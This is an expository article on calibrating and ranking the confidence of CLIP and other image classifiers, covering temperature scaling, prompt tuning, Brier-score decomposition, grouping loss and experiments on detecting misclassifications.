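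No fixed temperature can calibrate CLIP on both ordinary images and images deliberately altered to fool it. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) made tiny changes to images to cause misclassification, and found that CLIP was often more certain about the altered images than about the originals. A temperature high enough to correct CLIP's confidence on the altered images would make it badly underconfident on the originals. Lu and colleagues instead fine-tune the image encoder, which improves calibration on altered images but can also change the labels CLIP predicts.

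### Calibration after prompt tuning

Prompt tuning adapts CLIP by replacing the words around the class name with numbers adjusted during training, and it often damages calibration. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures this for CoOp, a method that learns the prompt from labelled images. On classes not used in tuning, the average ECE over 11 datasets was 4.4% for zero-shot CLIP and 12.5% for CoOp. Temperature scaling lowered CoOp's ECE only to 9.5%, and MBLS, a variant of label smoothing, lowered it only to 9.7%. Accuracy was 66.9% in the temperature scaling results and 68.3% for plain CoOp. Temperature scaling can't change accuracy, so the two sets of results must come from different tuned prompts, which makes the comparison between them less exact.

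Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) needs no labels. For each new image, it makes 64 altered copies, keeps the 10% with the most certain predictions, and adjusts the prompt to make their average prediction more certain. Because TPT optimizes for certainty, overconfidence is expected. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Confidence Gap*, compared TPT and several remedies on 11 datasets.

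| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 63.95% | 4.33% |
| TPT | 65.19% | 11.30% |
| TPT with C-TPT | 64.57% | 5.23% |
| TPT with O-TPT | 64.05% | 4.77% |
| TPT with A-TPT | 64.12% | 4.33% |
| TPT with SaLS | 65.20% | 9.94% |
| TPT with CoTS | 65.19% | 4.28% |

Three of the remedies change the tuning itself by spreading out the text embeddings of the classes. *C-TPT* (2024) found that prompts with lower ECE have class embeddings further from their common centre, so it pushes the embeddings outwards. *O-TPT* (2025) pushes them towards right angles with one another, and *A-TPT* (2025) widens the smallest angle between any two. None of them needs labels, but all can change the predicted class. In the comparison by Liang and colleagues, they lost between half and nearly all of the accuracy that TPT had gained, which left them little more accurate than zero-shot CLIP while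 needing more computation.

SaLS and CoTS rescale the logits after prompt tuning, without changing the tuned prompt. SaLS shrinks the logits until the gap between the largest and the smallest is back within its zero-shot range. CoTS, the method of Liang and colleagues, is temperature scaling that uses the confidence before tuning in place of labels. For each image, it picks the $T$ that brings the confidence after tuning closest to the confidence before tuning, averaged over the altered copies. Neither method changes TPT's predicted labels or accuracy.

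*Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows why this works. On ImageNet-A, TPT kept the zero-shot label for 83% of the images. Accuracy on those images could not have changed, yet average confidence rose by 13 percentage points and ECE by 10.5. The paper's method, ZAEC, also picks a temperature for each image without labels. It uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over all the classes. Where tuning has lowered the entropy, ZAEC raises the temperature just enough to restore the value from before tuning. Over five adaptation methods and 15 datasets, ZAEC had a lower average ECE than both SaLS and ordinary temperature scaling.

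CoTS and ZAEC both assume that zero-shot CLIP is well calibrated, so they reproduce its calibration errors when it is not. On Caltech101, zero-shot CLIP had an ECE of 5.9%. TPT lowered it to 4.4%, probably because the zero-shot model was underconfident and TPT's added confidence corrected this. CoTS removed the added confidence, and the ECE rose to 6.1%. A user with a few dozen labelled images could have checked whether the zero-shot model was underconfident.

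## Why can a perfectly calibrated model fail to single out its errors?

Calibration only constrains averages. Among predictions with confidence 0.7, 70% must be right, but it doesn't matter which ones, or whether the model ever uses another confidence. In the ten-image example from the first section, Model A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every label a confidence of 0.7, so its confidence can't distinguish errors from correct labels. Model B gives its seven right labels 0.6 and its three wrong ones 0.5, which separates them completely even though the model is badly calibrated. Splitting the Brier score into its parts measures this separation apart from calibration.

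### The parts of the Brier score

Sort the predictions into groups that share a confidence. Group $g$ contains a share $w_g$ of all predictions, has confidence $c_g$, and has accuracy $a_g$. With $\bar a$ for the overall accuracy, the binary Brier score is

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_g w_g (c_g-a_g)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_g w_g (a_g-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{base-rate uncertainty}}.$$

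The calibration error is like ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the groups. Base-rate uncertainty is the score a model would get if it used its overall accuracy as the confidence for every prediction. It depends only on how often the classifier is right, so a post-hoc method that leaves the predicted labels unchanged can't change it.

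The formula follows from the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcomes within one group, which is $(c_g-a_g)^2 + a_g(1-a_g)$. Averaging $a_g(1-a_g)$ over the groups gives $\bar a(1-\bar a)$ minus the resolution, which is the variance of the group accuracies.

| | Calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21 |
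| Model B | 0.187 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.187 − 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.187 |

Model A has only one group, so its resolution is 0. Model B has one group that is entirely right and one that is entirely wrong, which gives a resolution of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. No model with 70% accuracy can have a higher resolution, because resolution can't exceed base-rate uncertainty.

The confidence values $c_g$ appear only in the calibration error. Resolution depends on which predictions share a confidence, not on the value they share. A model can therefore have a calibration error of 0 and any resolution from zero to the maximum.

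Resolution alone doesn't measure ranking, because it ignores whether higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. Swapping Model B's two confidences would leave its resolution at 0.21 but lower its AUROC from 1 to 0. This can't happen in a calibrated model, where higher confidence always means higher accuracy.

### How well a calibrated model can rank

In a calibrated model every $a_g$ equals $c_g$, so resolution is just the variance of the confidences. AUROC also depends on their spread. If $S$ and $S'$ are the confidences of two predictions drawn at random, a calibrated model has

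$$\text{AUROC} = \frac12 + \frac{E\,|S-S'|}{4\,\bar a(1-\bar a)}.$$

Suppose half of a calibrated model's predictions have confidence 0.4 and the other half 0.6. Two random predictions differ in confidence by 0.2 half of the time, so their average difference is 0.1. Overall accuracy is 50%, and at that accuracy a calibrated model's AUROC for separating correct from wrong predictions is 0.5 plus the average difference, or 0.6. Out of 1,000 predictions, 200 of the 500 at confidence 0.6 are wrong and 200 of the 500 at 0.4 are right. No confidence threshold can separate right from wrong predictions within either group, because they all have the same confidence.

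If the confidences are instead spread evenly from 0 to 1, the accuracy is still 50% and the calibration is still perfect, but the average difference is 1/3 and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A softmax confidence has a narrower range, because the largest of $K$ probabilities can't be below $1/K$. With two classes and calibrated confidences spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, the AUROC is only 0.72.

Medical statisticians know this limit on AUROC well because they use AUROC to judge scores that predict disease. Cook (2007), in *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction*, credits the ceiling of 0.83 for evenly spread risks to George Diamond. For a population with an average risk of 10%, Cook gives a ceiling of 0.63 if most people's risk is close to the average and 0.76 if the risks vary more.

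Van Dalen (2026), in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, checked the effect by simulation. He gave each of 100,000 imaginary patients a risk and drew the outcomes with exactly those probabilities, so the risk score was perfectly calibrated by construction. He repeated this 1,000 times.

| Distribution of risk | AUROC | Brier score | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-shaped around 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
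| Even from 0 to 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Piled up near 0 and 1 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

(The last column is the base-rate uncertainty, 0.25 in all three cases, minus the Brier score.)

Cook concludes that calibration trades off against discrimination, the medical term for ranking, and that a model typically can't be perfect at both. This is reasonable in her setting because whether a healthy person has a heart attack in the next ten years is partly chance, so calibrated scores have to be intermediate for many people. A model can be perfect at both only if every true risk is 0 or 1. Cook thinks this may hold in diagnosis, where the patient already either has the disease or doesn't.

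Image classification is like diagnosis in that chance usually plays no part in whether the answer is right. Given the same image and class names, CLIP always returns the same label, which is either right or wrong unless the picture is ambiguous or the reference label is doubtful. The task therefore allows a calibrated confidence to be near 1 for right labels and near 0 for wrong ones. If it isn't, the score is missing information about which labels are wrong.

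### Grouping loss

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, measure this missing information as grouping loss, which comes from differences in accuracy among predictions with the same confidence. In one of their examples, a calibrated classifier gives a group of people a cancer risk of 0.6, and 60% of them have cancer. But everyone in one subgroup could have cancer, compared with only 20% of another. The 0.6 estimate would then be correct on average but badly wrong for both subgroups.

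For an image $x$ with confidence $s$, let $q$ be the probability that the label is right given everything in the image, and let $c$ be the accuracy among all predictions with confidence $s$. The Brier score is then also

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{E(s-c)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{E(c-q)^2}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{E\,[q(1-q)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}.$$

Irreducible loss comes from chance or ambiguity that no score could remove. Comparing the two formulas shows that grouping loss and irreducible loss add up to base-rate uncertainty minus resolution. If every image clearly belongs to one class, $q$ is always 0 or 1 and the irreducible loss is 0. Grouping loss is then the difference between the highest possible resolution and the confidence score's actual resolution. This difference is 0.21 for Model A and 0 for Model B.

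Perez-Lebel and colleagues also prove what recalibration does to grouping loss. If a recalibration method replaces $s$ with a new confidence $s'$, then for the Brier score

$$\text{GL}(s') = \text{GL}(s) + E\,[\text{Var}(c \mid s')].$$

The extra term is zero if the method maps different old confidences to different new ones, and positive if it merges predictions whose accuracies differ. Histogram binning with a wide bin merges Model B's predictions in this way. All ten fall into the same bin, and because 70% of them are right, each gets a new confidence of 0.7. This turns Model B into Model A, lowering the calibration error from 0.187 to 0 and raising the grouping loss from 0 to 0.21.

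Measuring grouping loss is harder than measuring calibration error because nobody knows $q$ for an individual image. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They put predictions with similar confidence in the same bin, then use a decision tree to split each bin into regions based on the network's internal features. They build the tree on one part of the data and measure each region's accuracy on the rest. Large differences in accuracy between regions of the same bin indicate grouping loss. The estimate subtracts the differences expected from small samples and from variation in confidence within a bin.

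They applied this to 15 ordinary image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Most had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 pictures of ImageNet classes in forms such as paintings, toys and tattoos. Isotonic regression calibrated one of them, ConvNeXt Tiny, but the network remained strongly overconfident on one part of the images and underconfident on the other. The split seemed to reflect how realistic a picture was or what kind of rendition it was. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

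Ordinary photographs can still have grouping loss that the decision tree couldn't find in the features. Some labels with a confidence of 0.7 are right and others are wrong, and for clear images that difference is grouping loss by definition. A more flexible method might find some of it, and a detector that uses the features could then beat one that uses only the confidence.

### The argument that calibration impairs detection

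Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Confidence Calibration for Misclassification Detection in VLMs*, make the stronger claim that standard calibration "inherently impairs" misclassification detection. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) had found in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that many calibration methods are useless or harmful for detecting errors, and Huang, Xu and colleagues wanted to explain why.

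Their argument starts from the reliability diagram. Let $f(s)$ be the accuracy at confidence $s$ and $w(s)$ the density of predictions there. If a detector accepts all predictions with confidence of at least $r$, the share of accepted labels that are right is

$$\text{Prec}^+ = \frac{\int_r^1 w(s)\,f(s)\,ds}{\int_r^1 w(s)\,ds}.$$

This is the area under the reliability curve to the right of $r$, weighted by the number of predictions at each confidence. The share of flagged labels that are wrong, $\text{Prec}^-$, is the weighted area above the curve to the left of $r$. A good detector therefore needs a curve that is low to the left of $r$ and high to the right.

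Under perfect calibration, $f(s)=s$, so $\text{Prec}^+$ is the average confidence of the accepted predictions and $\text{Prec}^-$ is one minus the average confidence of the flagged ones. If confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5, both are 0.75. $\text{Prec}^+$ can reach 1 only if every accepted prediction has confidence 1. Huang and colleagues consider this unrealistic because CLIP's confidences are widely spread, and they show this spread in histograms for two datasets.

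They then look for a better reliability curve than the diagonal. Among curves that start at 0, end at 1 and never fall, the one that maximizes both areas is a step, with an accuracy of 0 below a confidence of 0.5 and an accuracy of 1 above it. A step is too abrupt to train towards, so they smooth it into a normalized sigmoid,

$$\Psi(s) = \frac{\sigma\!\left(\frac{s-0.5}{\lambda}\right)-\sigma\!\left(\frac{-0.5}{\lambda}\right)}{\sigma\!\left(\frac{0.5}{\lambda}\right)-\sigma\!\left(\frac{-0.5}{\lambda}\right)}, \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

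The parameter $\lambda$ controls how steep the curve is. The curve approaches the diagonal as $\lambda$ grows and the step as $\lambda$ shrinks towards 0. Huang and colleagues used 0.05 for five of their six datasets and 0.1 for the other. The table shows the accuracy the curve prescribes at four confidence levels.

| | $s=0.2$ | $s=0.4$ | $s=0.6$ | $s=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal (calibrated) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
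| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| $\lambda = 0.05$ | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.998 |

A model that follows this curve is deliberately miscalibrated. It is underconfident above 0.5 and overconfident below, much like Model B.

Huang and colleagues prove that $\text{Prec}^+$ is at least as high on the curve as on the diagonal for any threshold above 0.5, and that the same holds for $\text{Prec}^-$ for any threshold below 0.5. With evenly spread confidences and a threshold of 0.6, for example, $\text{Prec}^+$ is 0.98 on the curve with $\lambda=0.05$ and 0.80 on the diagonal. The curve also mixes right and wrong labels less, because its accuracy at every confidence is at least as far from 50%.

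### What the theorems establish

The precision formula follows from the definition of precision, so it holds for any model, calibrated or not. The result for perfect calibration is also correct, and it explains why calibration isn't enough. If a calibrated model's confidences are mostly in the middle, using them to detect errors means either accepting many wrong labels or flagging many correct ones.

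The comparison of the two curves is also mathematically valid, but it doesn't show that calibrating a model makes it worse at finding errors. It uses the same density $w(s)$ for both curves, whereas recalibrating a model changes its confidences and therefore the density. For example, the model above that follows the curve with $\lambda=0.05$ and has evenly spread confidences accepts 40% of its predictions at a threshold of 0.6, and 98% of those are right. We can calibrate it by replacing each confidence with the accuracy at that confidence, so that 0.6 becomes 0.88 and 0.8 becomes 0.998. The reliability curve is then the diagonal, and at a threshold of 0.88 the model accepts the same 40% of predictions, with 98% of them right.

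The calibrated model in the theorem's comparison is thus different from the one that calibration would produce. With evenly spread confidences, a model on the diagonal has a resolution of 0.083, while a model on the curve has a resolution of 0.20. The second model's confidences are more informative about its errors, and they remain so after calibration.

Following the target curve doesn't guarantee good detection either. If Model A lowered its single confidence from 0.7 to 0.54, it would lie on the curve with $\lambda=0.05$, where the target accuracy is 0.7, but its AUROC would still be 0.5. A calibrated model with evenly spread confidences can also be moved exactly onto the curve by changing 0.88 to 0.6, 0.12 to 0.4, and every other confidence accordingly. This keeps its predictions in the same order, so its AUROC remains 5/6. Its precision at a threshold of 0.6 rises from 0.80 to 0.94,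 but only because the model now accepts 12% of its predictions instead of 40%. Raising the threshold to 0.88 on the original confidences would have accepted the same predictions.

More generally, any strictly increasing change to the confidences preserves AUROC, so Model B can become perfect at both calibration and detecting its errors. Changing its 0.6 to 1 and its 0.5 to 0 reduces the calibration error and Brier score to 0 and leaves the AUROC at 1. Cook allows for this case, in which every probability is 0 or 1.

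Exact calibration can't lower AUROC, even when the reliability curve isn't increasing. Suppose that labels with confidence 0.7 are right 60% of the time and labels with confidence 0.6 are right 65% of the time. Replacing each group's confidence with the group's accuracy improves AUROC because the more accurate group now ranks higher. If two groups have the same accuracy, giving them the same confidence leaves AUROC unchanged.

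The theorems therefore support the claim in the body of Huang and colleagues' paper that calibration is insufficient for misclassification detection, but not the abstract's claim that calibration inherently impairs it. Particular calibration methods can still harm detection. Binning can merge predictions that the original confidence kept apart, as it did with Model B, and methods that retrain the network can change which predictions get high confidence. Temperature scaling can also reorder predictions when there are more than two classes, because it uses all the logits and not just the top probability. These effects come from the methods, and confidence can be perfectly calibrated without them.

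### The curve as a training target

The best defence of Huang and colleagues is that they use the curve to train a small network that gives each image its own temperature, rather than to rescale a fixed ranking. Two images with the same original confidence can then get different new ones, so their order can change and resolution can improve.

The network can do this because it uses more than the confidence. Suppose CLIP labels two pictures "dog" with confidence 0.88, and one is a clear photograph while the other is a type of drawing that CLIP often misclassifies. No function of the confidence alone can separate them. A network that also takes the image embedding as input may learn to lower the confidence for such drawings, which reduces grouping loss.

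During training, the penalty is based on $1-\Psi(s)$ for a correct prediction with confidence $s$ and on $\Psi(s)$ for a wrong one. With $\lambda=0.05$, the penalty for a wrong prediction is 0.998 at a confidence of 0.8 but 0.12 at 0.4. This pushes the network to raise its confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones. The objection about a fixed density doesn't apply here, because training can change the confidences.

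The defence justifies the extra inputs and the separate temperatures better than it justifies departing from calibration. The same network could learn to minimize the Brier score for correctness, which rewards resolution as well as calibration. Its ideal output would be $q$, the probability that this particular label is right, which is calibrated and has no grouping loss. Ranking predictions by $q$ also meets Zhu and colleagues' definition of an ideal ranking, in which one prediction ranks above another if it is more likely to be right. With enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, calibration and ideal ranking don't conflict.

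With little data, the curve might still help by directing training towards borderline cases. At $\lambda=0.05$, a small change in confidence affects the penalty about 100 times as much near 0.5 as near 0.8, which should be useful if most mistakes are close to the threshold. It is less useful for a wrong label with a confidence of 0.95, because the penalty is almost at its maximum and barely falls when the confidence drops a little. Very small values of $\lambda$ leave only a few predictions near 0.5 with much influence, which may explain why Huang and colleagues found them unstable.

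The training loss includes a second penalty that doesn't use the target curve. It raises the probability of the correct class when the predicted label is right and evens out the class probabilities when the predicted label is wrong, so it also acts on very confident errors. Averaged over the six datasets, training with this penalty alone achieved about 85% of the full method's gain in AUROC, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the target curve.

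## Can changing the temperature change which errors are caught?

Changing the temperature can change which errors are caught if there are at least three classes. Temperature scaling never changes the predicted labels, but it can change how images rank by confidence, and therefore which ones a detector flags.

Changing the temperature can change which errors are caught, because temperature scaling acts on all the logits before the softmax combines them into one confidence, and this can reorder the examples by confidence. The opposite claim is common because it holds for similar methods. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), for example, states that monotone post-hoc calibration can't improve selective classification because it preserves the original order of the scores. This is true of any strictly increasing function of the confidence, but temperature scaling isn't such a function.

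### Two images that swap places

For one image, let $g_j$ be the gap between the top logit and the logit of class $j$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the top class's term gives

$$\text{confidence}(T) = \frac{1}{\sum_j \exp(-g_j/T)}.$$

The top class has a gap of 0 and adds 1 to the sum. Every other class adds a number between 0 and 1, which is larger when the class's gap is smaller or the temperature is higher.

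With two classes, each image has only one gap besides the zero. The image with the larger gap has the higher confidence at every temperature, so temperature scaling can't reorder images or change AUROC. With three classes, two gaps affect the confidence, and the temperature changes how much each one counts. Suppose image A has gaps of 1 and 10, and image B has gaps of 2 and 2.

| | $T=0.5$ | $T=1$ | $T=1.5$ | $T=10$ |
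|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A (gaps 1 and 10) | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.660 | 0.440 |
| Image B (gaps 2 and 2) | 0.965 | 0.787 | 0.655 | 0.379 |

Image B has the higher confidence at $T=1$, and image A has the higher confidence at $T=10$. Their order switches at a temperature of about 1.45, which is well within the range people use. LeVine and colleagues found that the best temperatures for two CLIP models were about 1.35 and 1.55, on either side of 1.45.

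Image A has one close rival class and one very unlikely class, such as a dog that could be a wolf but not a seaplane. Image B has two rivals that are both moderately far behind. B gets the higher confidence at $T=1$, and A gets it at $T=10$. If only B's label is right, $T=1$ therefore ranks the pair correctly, and if only A's is right, $T=10$ does. If both labels are right or both are wrong, swapping the two images doesn't affect AUROC. The formula therefore implies that temperature can affect detection, but whether a higher or lower temperature helps has to be tested on data.

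### What low and high temperatures rank by

At a low temperature, the class with the smallest gap dominates the sum. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, derive the approximation

$$\text{confidence}(T) \approx \frac{1}{1+\exp(-m/T)},$$

where $m$ is the top-two margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest logits. This rises with $m$, so a very low temperature ranks images by their margin and ignores all the other classes. Image B has a margin of 2 and image A a margin of 1, so B comes first.

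At a high temperature, every $g_j/T$ is small and $\exp(-g_j/T)$ is close to $1-g_j/T$. With $K$ classes, the confidence is then approximately

$$\text{confidence}(T) \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{\bar g}{KT},$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gap over all $K$ classes, including the zero. This average equals the top logit minus the mean logit. It is 3.67 for image A and 1.33 for image B, so A comes first. A very high temperature thus gives a hopeless class as much say in the ranking as the closest rival.

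Changing the temperature can't reverse the confidence ranking of some pairs of images. If the smallest gap between one image's top class score and its other scores is larger than the other image's smallest gap, its second-smallest gap is larger than the other's second-smallest, and so on, the first image has higher confidence at every temperature. A clear photograph and a very doubtful one often differ in this way, which is one reason to expect most temperature changes to have modest effects.

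Changing the temperature has much more room to reorder images when the classifier has many classes. At temperature $T$ with $K$ classes, if one image's margin exceeds another's by more than $T\ln(K-1)$, the first image always has the higher confidence, whatever their other gaps. At $T=1$, this limit is 0.7 logit units for three classes and 6.9 for 1,000.

### Experiments with temperatures fitted for calibration

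Zhu and colleagues tested temperature scaling on several ordinary image classifiers. They set aside a tenth of the training images, fitted $T$ on them, and found that the scaling made error detection worse. They then chose $T$ using the test images, which isn't possible in practice but indicates how much there is to gain. The improvement over unscaled confidence was negligible.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) came to the opposite conclusion in a much larger study, *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, which evaluated 523 trained ImageNet classifiers, including versions of CLIP. Before scaling, the classifiers' AUROCs ranged from 77% to 88%, with a median of 85%. Temperature scaling raised the AUROC of most models but lowered it for some. The models that started with the lowest AUROCs closed most of the gap to the mediocre ones. The models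 that improved tended to have a fitted temperature below 1, while AUROC tended to fall for models with a temperature above 1.

This pattern may explain the disagreement. A temperature above 1 corrects overconfidence and gives more weight to classes that score far below the top one, while a temperature below 1 corrects underconfidence and gives them less. Many of the 523 classifiers came from modern training recipes that can produce underconfidence. The networks Zhu and colleagues tested had simpler training, which usually leads to overconfidence, so their fitted temperatures were probably above 1.

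Cattelan and Silva show why the distant classes can be a problem, using EfficientNet-B3, an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes. At $T=1$, the classes ranked 100th or lower together added about twice as much to the sum in the confidence formula as the second-ranked class did, even though they are nearly always irrelevant to whether the label is right. At a temperature tuned to detect misclassifications, their combined contribution fell to 0.5% of the second-ranked class's.

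Cattelan and Silva suspect label smoothing and mixup as causes. This is plausible especially for label smoothing, because it trains a network to give some probability to every wrong class. They had expected overconfidence to be the cause of poor detection, but in their experiments, models with very high confidences tended to rank their errors better, and the models that gained from adjustment tended to be underconfident.

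### Tuning the temperature for detection

Cattelan and Silva also chose the $T$ with the lowest AURC instead of the lowest NLL. They tried every temperature from 0.01 to 3 in steps of 0.01 on 5,000 labelled ImageNet images, tested the chosen temperature on another 45,000, and repeated this for ten random splits. The best temperature for detection was generally below 1.

The table gives AUROCs for two of the 84 classifiers. EfficientNet-V2-XL is accurate but was the worst of the 523 at ranking its errors. VGG16, which is older and less accurate, already ranked its errors well.

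| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP at $T=1$ | 77.3% | 86.6% |
| MSP, $T$ with the lowest NLL | 81.1% | 86.5% |
| MSP, $T$ with the lowest AURC | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| Top-two margin | 86.0% | 84.8% |
| Top logit | 63.5% | 78.8% |
| Top logit after normalization | 87.4% | 85.5% |

For EfficientNet-V2-XL, fitting the temperature for calibration gave less than half of the gain that temperature scaling could provide. Tuning it for detection worked about as well as ranking by the top-two margin, as the low-temperature formula predicts. For VGG16, no temperature helped noticeably, and ranking by the margin alone lowered AUROC by almost two percentage points, so the classes ranked below the top two evidently contained some useful information.

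At a very high temperature, confidence ranks predictions by the top logit minus the mean logit. Cattelan and Silva found that the mean is already close to zero in most of their models. If that is also true of these two models, a very high temperature would give results similar to the top-logit row, with much worse detection for both.

Cattelan and Silva measured detection across all 84 classifiers with a normalized AURC, which divides a score's excess AURC by that of a random ranking. It is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 on average for a random one. Fitting the temperature by NLL improved it by 0.037 on average, and tuning the temperature by AURC improved it by 0.058. Cattelan and Silva counted any loss, and any gain below 0.01, as zero, because a user could go back to the original confidence. The averages are therefore fair estimates for someone who checks the result on labelled images, but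 they leave out the harm to someone who applies a calibration temperature without checking.

The most effective method replaced the softmax altogether. It subtracts the mean logit from every logit, measures the overall size of the resulting values, and divides the largest by that size:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\max_k (z_k-\bar z)}{\left(\sum_j |z_j-\bar z|^p\right)^{1/p}}.$$

Doubling all of an image's logits raises its softmax confidence but leaves this score unchanged, because the top and bottom of the fraction both double. Dividing by the size of the logits works like giving each image its own temperature. In a large ImageNet model, subtracting the mean leaves most classes with values close to zero, so they add little to the sum when $p$ is large. The user chooses $p$ by trying a few whole numbers on labelled images.

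This normalization improved the average by 0.069 and needed fewer than 500 labelled images to get close to its best performance. With 500 images, its average gain was 0.067, while the gain from the AURC-tuned temperature fell from 0.058 to 0.052. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, no threshold on the original confidence brought the error rate among accepted predictions below 5%, but a threshold on the normalized score could accept predictions for 55% of the images with an error rate of 2%.

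Post-hoc adjustment gave considerable gains for 58 of the 84 classifiers, but for the other 26 the original MSP was about as good as anything else tested. Fitting the temperature by NLL gave the best calibration but only small improvements in ranking, while combining the normalization with a softmax improved ranking but sometimes damaged calibration.

### The limits of temperature scaling

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares a classifier's accuracy at each coverage with the best accuracy that any ranking could give. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, a perfect ranking gives 100% accuracy up to 80% coverage. At 90% coverage, the best possible accuracy is 0.8/0.9, or 88.9%, because some errors must be included. If a real ranking achieves 86% there, the gap is 2.9 percentage points. The average gap over all coverages is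 the excess AURC.

Temperature scaling can reorder images and so reduce the gap slightly, but Rabanser and Papernot argue that this effect is inherently limited. In their experiments with three networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved ECE for all three but left the excess AURC almost unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the excess AURC the most.

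The paper's description of temperature scaling is inconsistent. The theoretical part explains why it is not monotone in the softmax probabilities, but the experimental part presents its small effect as a limitation of monotone calibration. The small effect is real but needs a different explanation. The temperature was chosen for calibration, as is usual, so the experiment shows little about what a temperature tuned for ranking could achieve. Tuning the temperature for ranking raised AUROC by almost nine percentage points for EfficientNet-V2-XL.

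Still, no temperature can separate two images with the same gaps between their logits. Separating them requires information beyond the logits, such as the image embedding or the predictions of other networks. This supports Rabanser and Papernot's recommendation to use scores based on richer information, at least for models whose logits already rank errors about as well as they can.

### A possible example with CLIP

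Temperature could matter even more for CLIP, because its logits are cosine similarities multiplied by about 100. Leaving out the multiplier is the same as setting $T=100$, which moves the confidence close to the high-temperature extreme.

Suppose there are 100 classes and CLIP labels two photographs "dog", each with a similarity of 0.27. The clear photograph has a similarity of 0.15 with every other class. The ambiguous one has a similarity of 0.265 with "wolf" and 0.15 with the remaining 98 classes. With the multiplier, the clear photograph gets a confidence of 0.999 and the ambiguous one 0.622, so a detector can easily tell them apart. Without the multiplier, the confidences are 0.01126 and 0.01125. If the ambiguous photograph's similarities with the 98 unrelated classes were 0.002 lower, it would get the higher confidence despite its near tie with "wolf".

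Results from Dong and colleagues may show this effect in practice. They compared MSP with maximum concept matching (MCM) on the same CLIP predictions. MCM is a score from research on out-of-distribution detection and, like MSP, uses a softmax over the similarities between an image and the class names.

| Dataset | CLIP's accuracy | AUROC of MSP | AUROC of MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 93.3% | 87.0% | 61.0% |
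| Pets (breeds) | 88.2% | 89.9% | 77.0% |
| Flowers102 (species) | 67.4% | 85.9% | 78.2% |
| Cars (models) | 65.6% | 82.0% | 63.8% |
| UCF101 (actions) | 65.2% | 86.0% | 74.1% |
| DTD (textures) | 44.4% | 79.8% | 78.2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% |
| Aircraft (models) | 23.9% | 72.6% | 72.6% |

A higher temperature in MCM would explain why it ranks errors so much worse on most of these datasets. This is unconfirmed, because the two scores may also differ in other ways and the name MCM doesn't specify the temperature. Computing the same softmax confidence at several temperatures, with everything else unchanged, could test this explanation.

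The difference between the scores also varies with CLIP's accuracy. It is at most about five percentage points on the three datasets where CLIP misclassifies most images, and between 8 and 26 points on the other five. Fine-grained classes don't seem to explain this variation, since the scores are tied on aircraft models but 18 points apart on car models.

On Aircraft, MSP and MCM are tied by AUROC (72.62% and 72.58%), but they don't catch the same errors. When the threshold accepts 95% of the correct labels, MSP also accepts 86% of the wrong ones and MCM accepts 82%. A user would therefore catch more errors with MCM at that threshold, although MSP is as good or better by AUROC on all eight datasets.

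## Do calibration methods help or harm error detection in experiments?

Several training methods that improve a classifier's calibration make its errors harder to detect, but others improve both calibration and error detection. Fitting a single temperature after training usually makes little difference to detection. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary image classifiers. There is much less evidence on CLIP, and it is newer.

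### Training methods that improve calibration

Zhu and colleagues trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, comparing ordinary training with five methods that other researchers had found to improve calibration. The methods were label smoothing, mixup, focal loss, a penalty on large logits, and CS-KD, which penalizes a network for giving different predictions to images of the same class. Zhu and colleagues trained each combination three times and averaged the results.

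Calibration improved as expected. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, mixup lowered the ECE from 4.14% to 2.97%, and focal loss to 1.60%. But the networks became worse at ranking their errors below their correct predictions, as the following AUROCs on CIFAR-10 show.

| Training | ResNet110 | WideResNet | DenseNet | ConvMixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.76% | 93.24% | 92.87% | 92.02% |
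| Focal loss | 90.70% | 91.86% | 92.31% | 91.32% |
| Mixup | 86.93% | 91.18% | 91.17% | 90.25% |
| Logit penalty | 87.19% | 91.08% | 91.40% | 88.35% |
| CS-KD | 85.89% | 88.13% | 88.02% | 88.02% |
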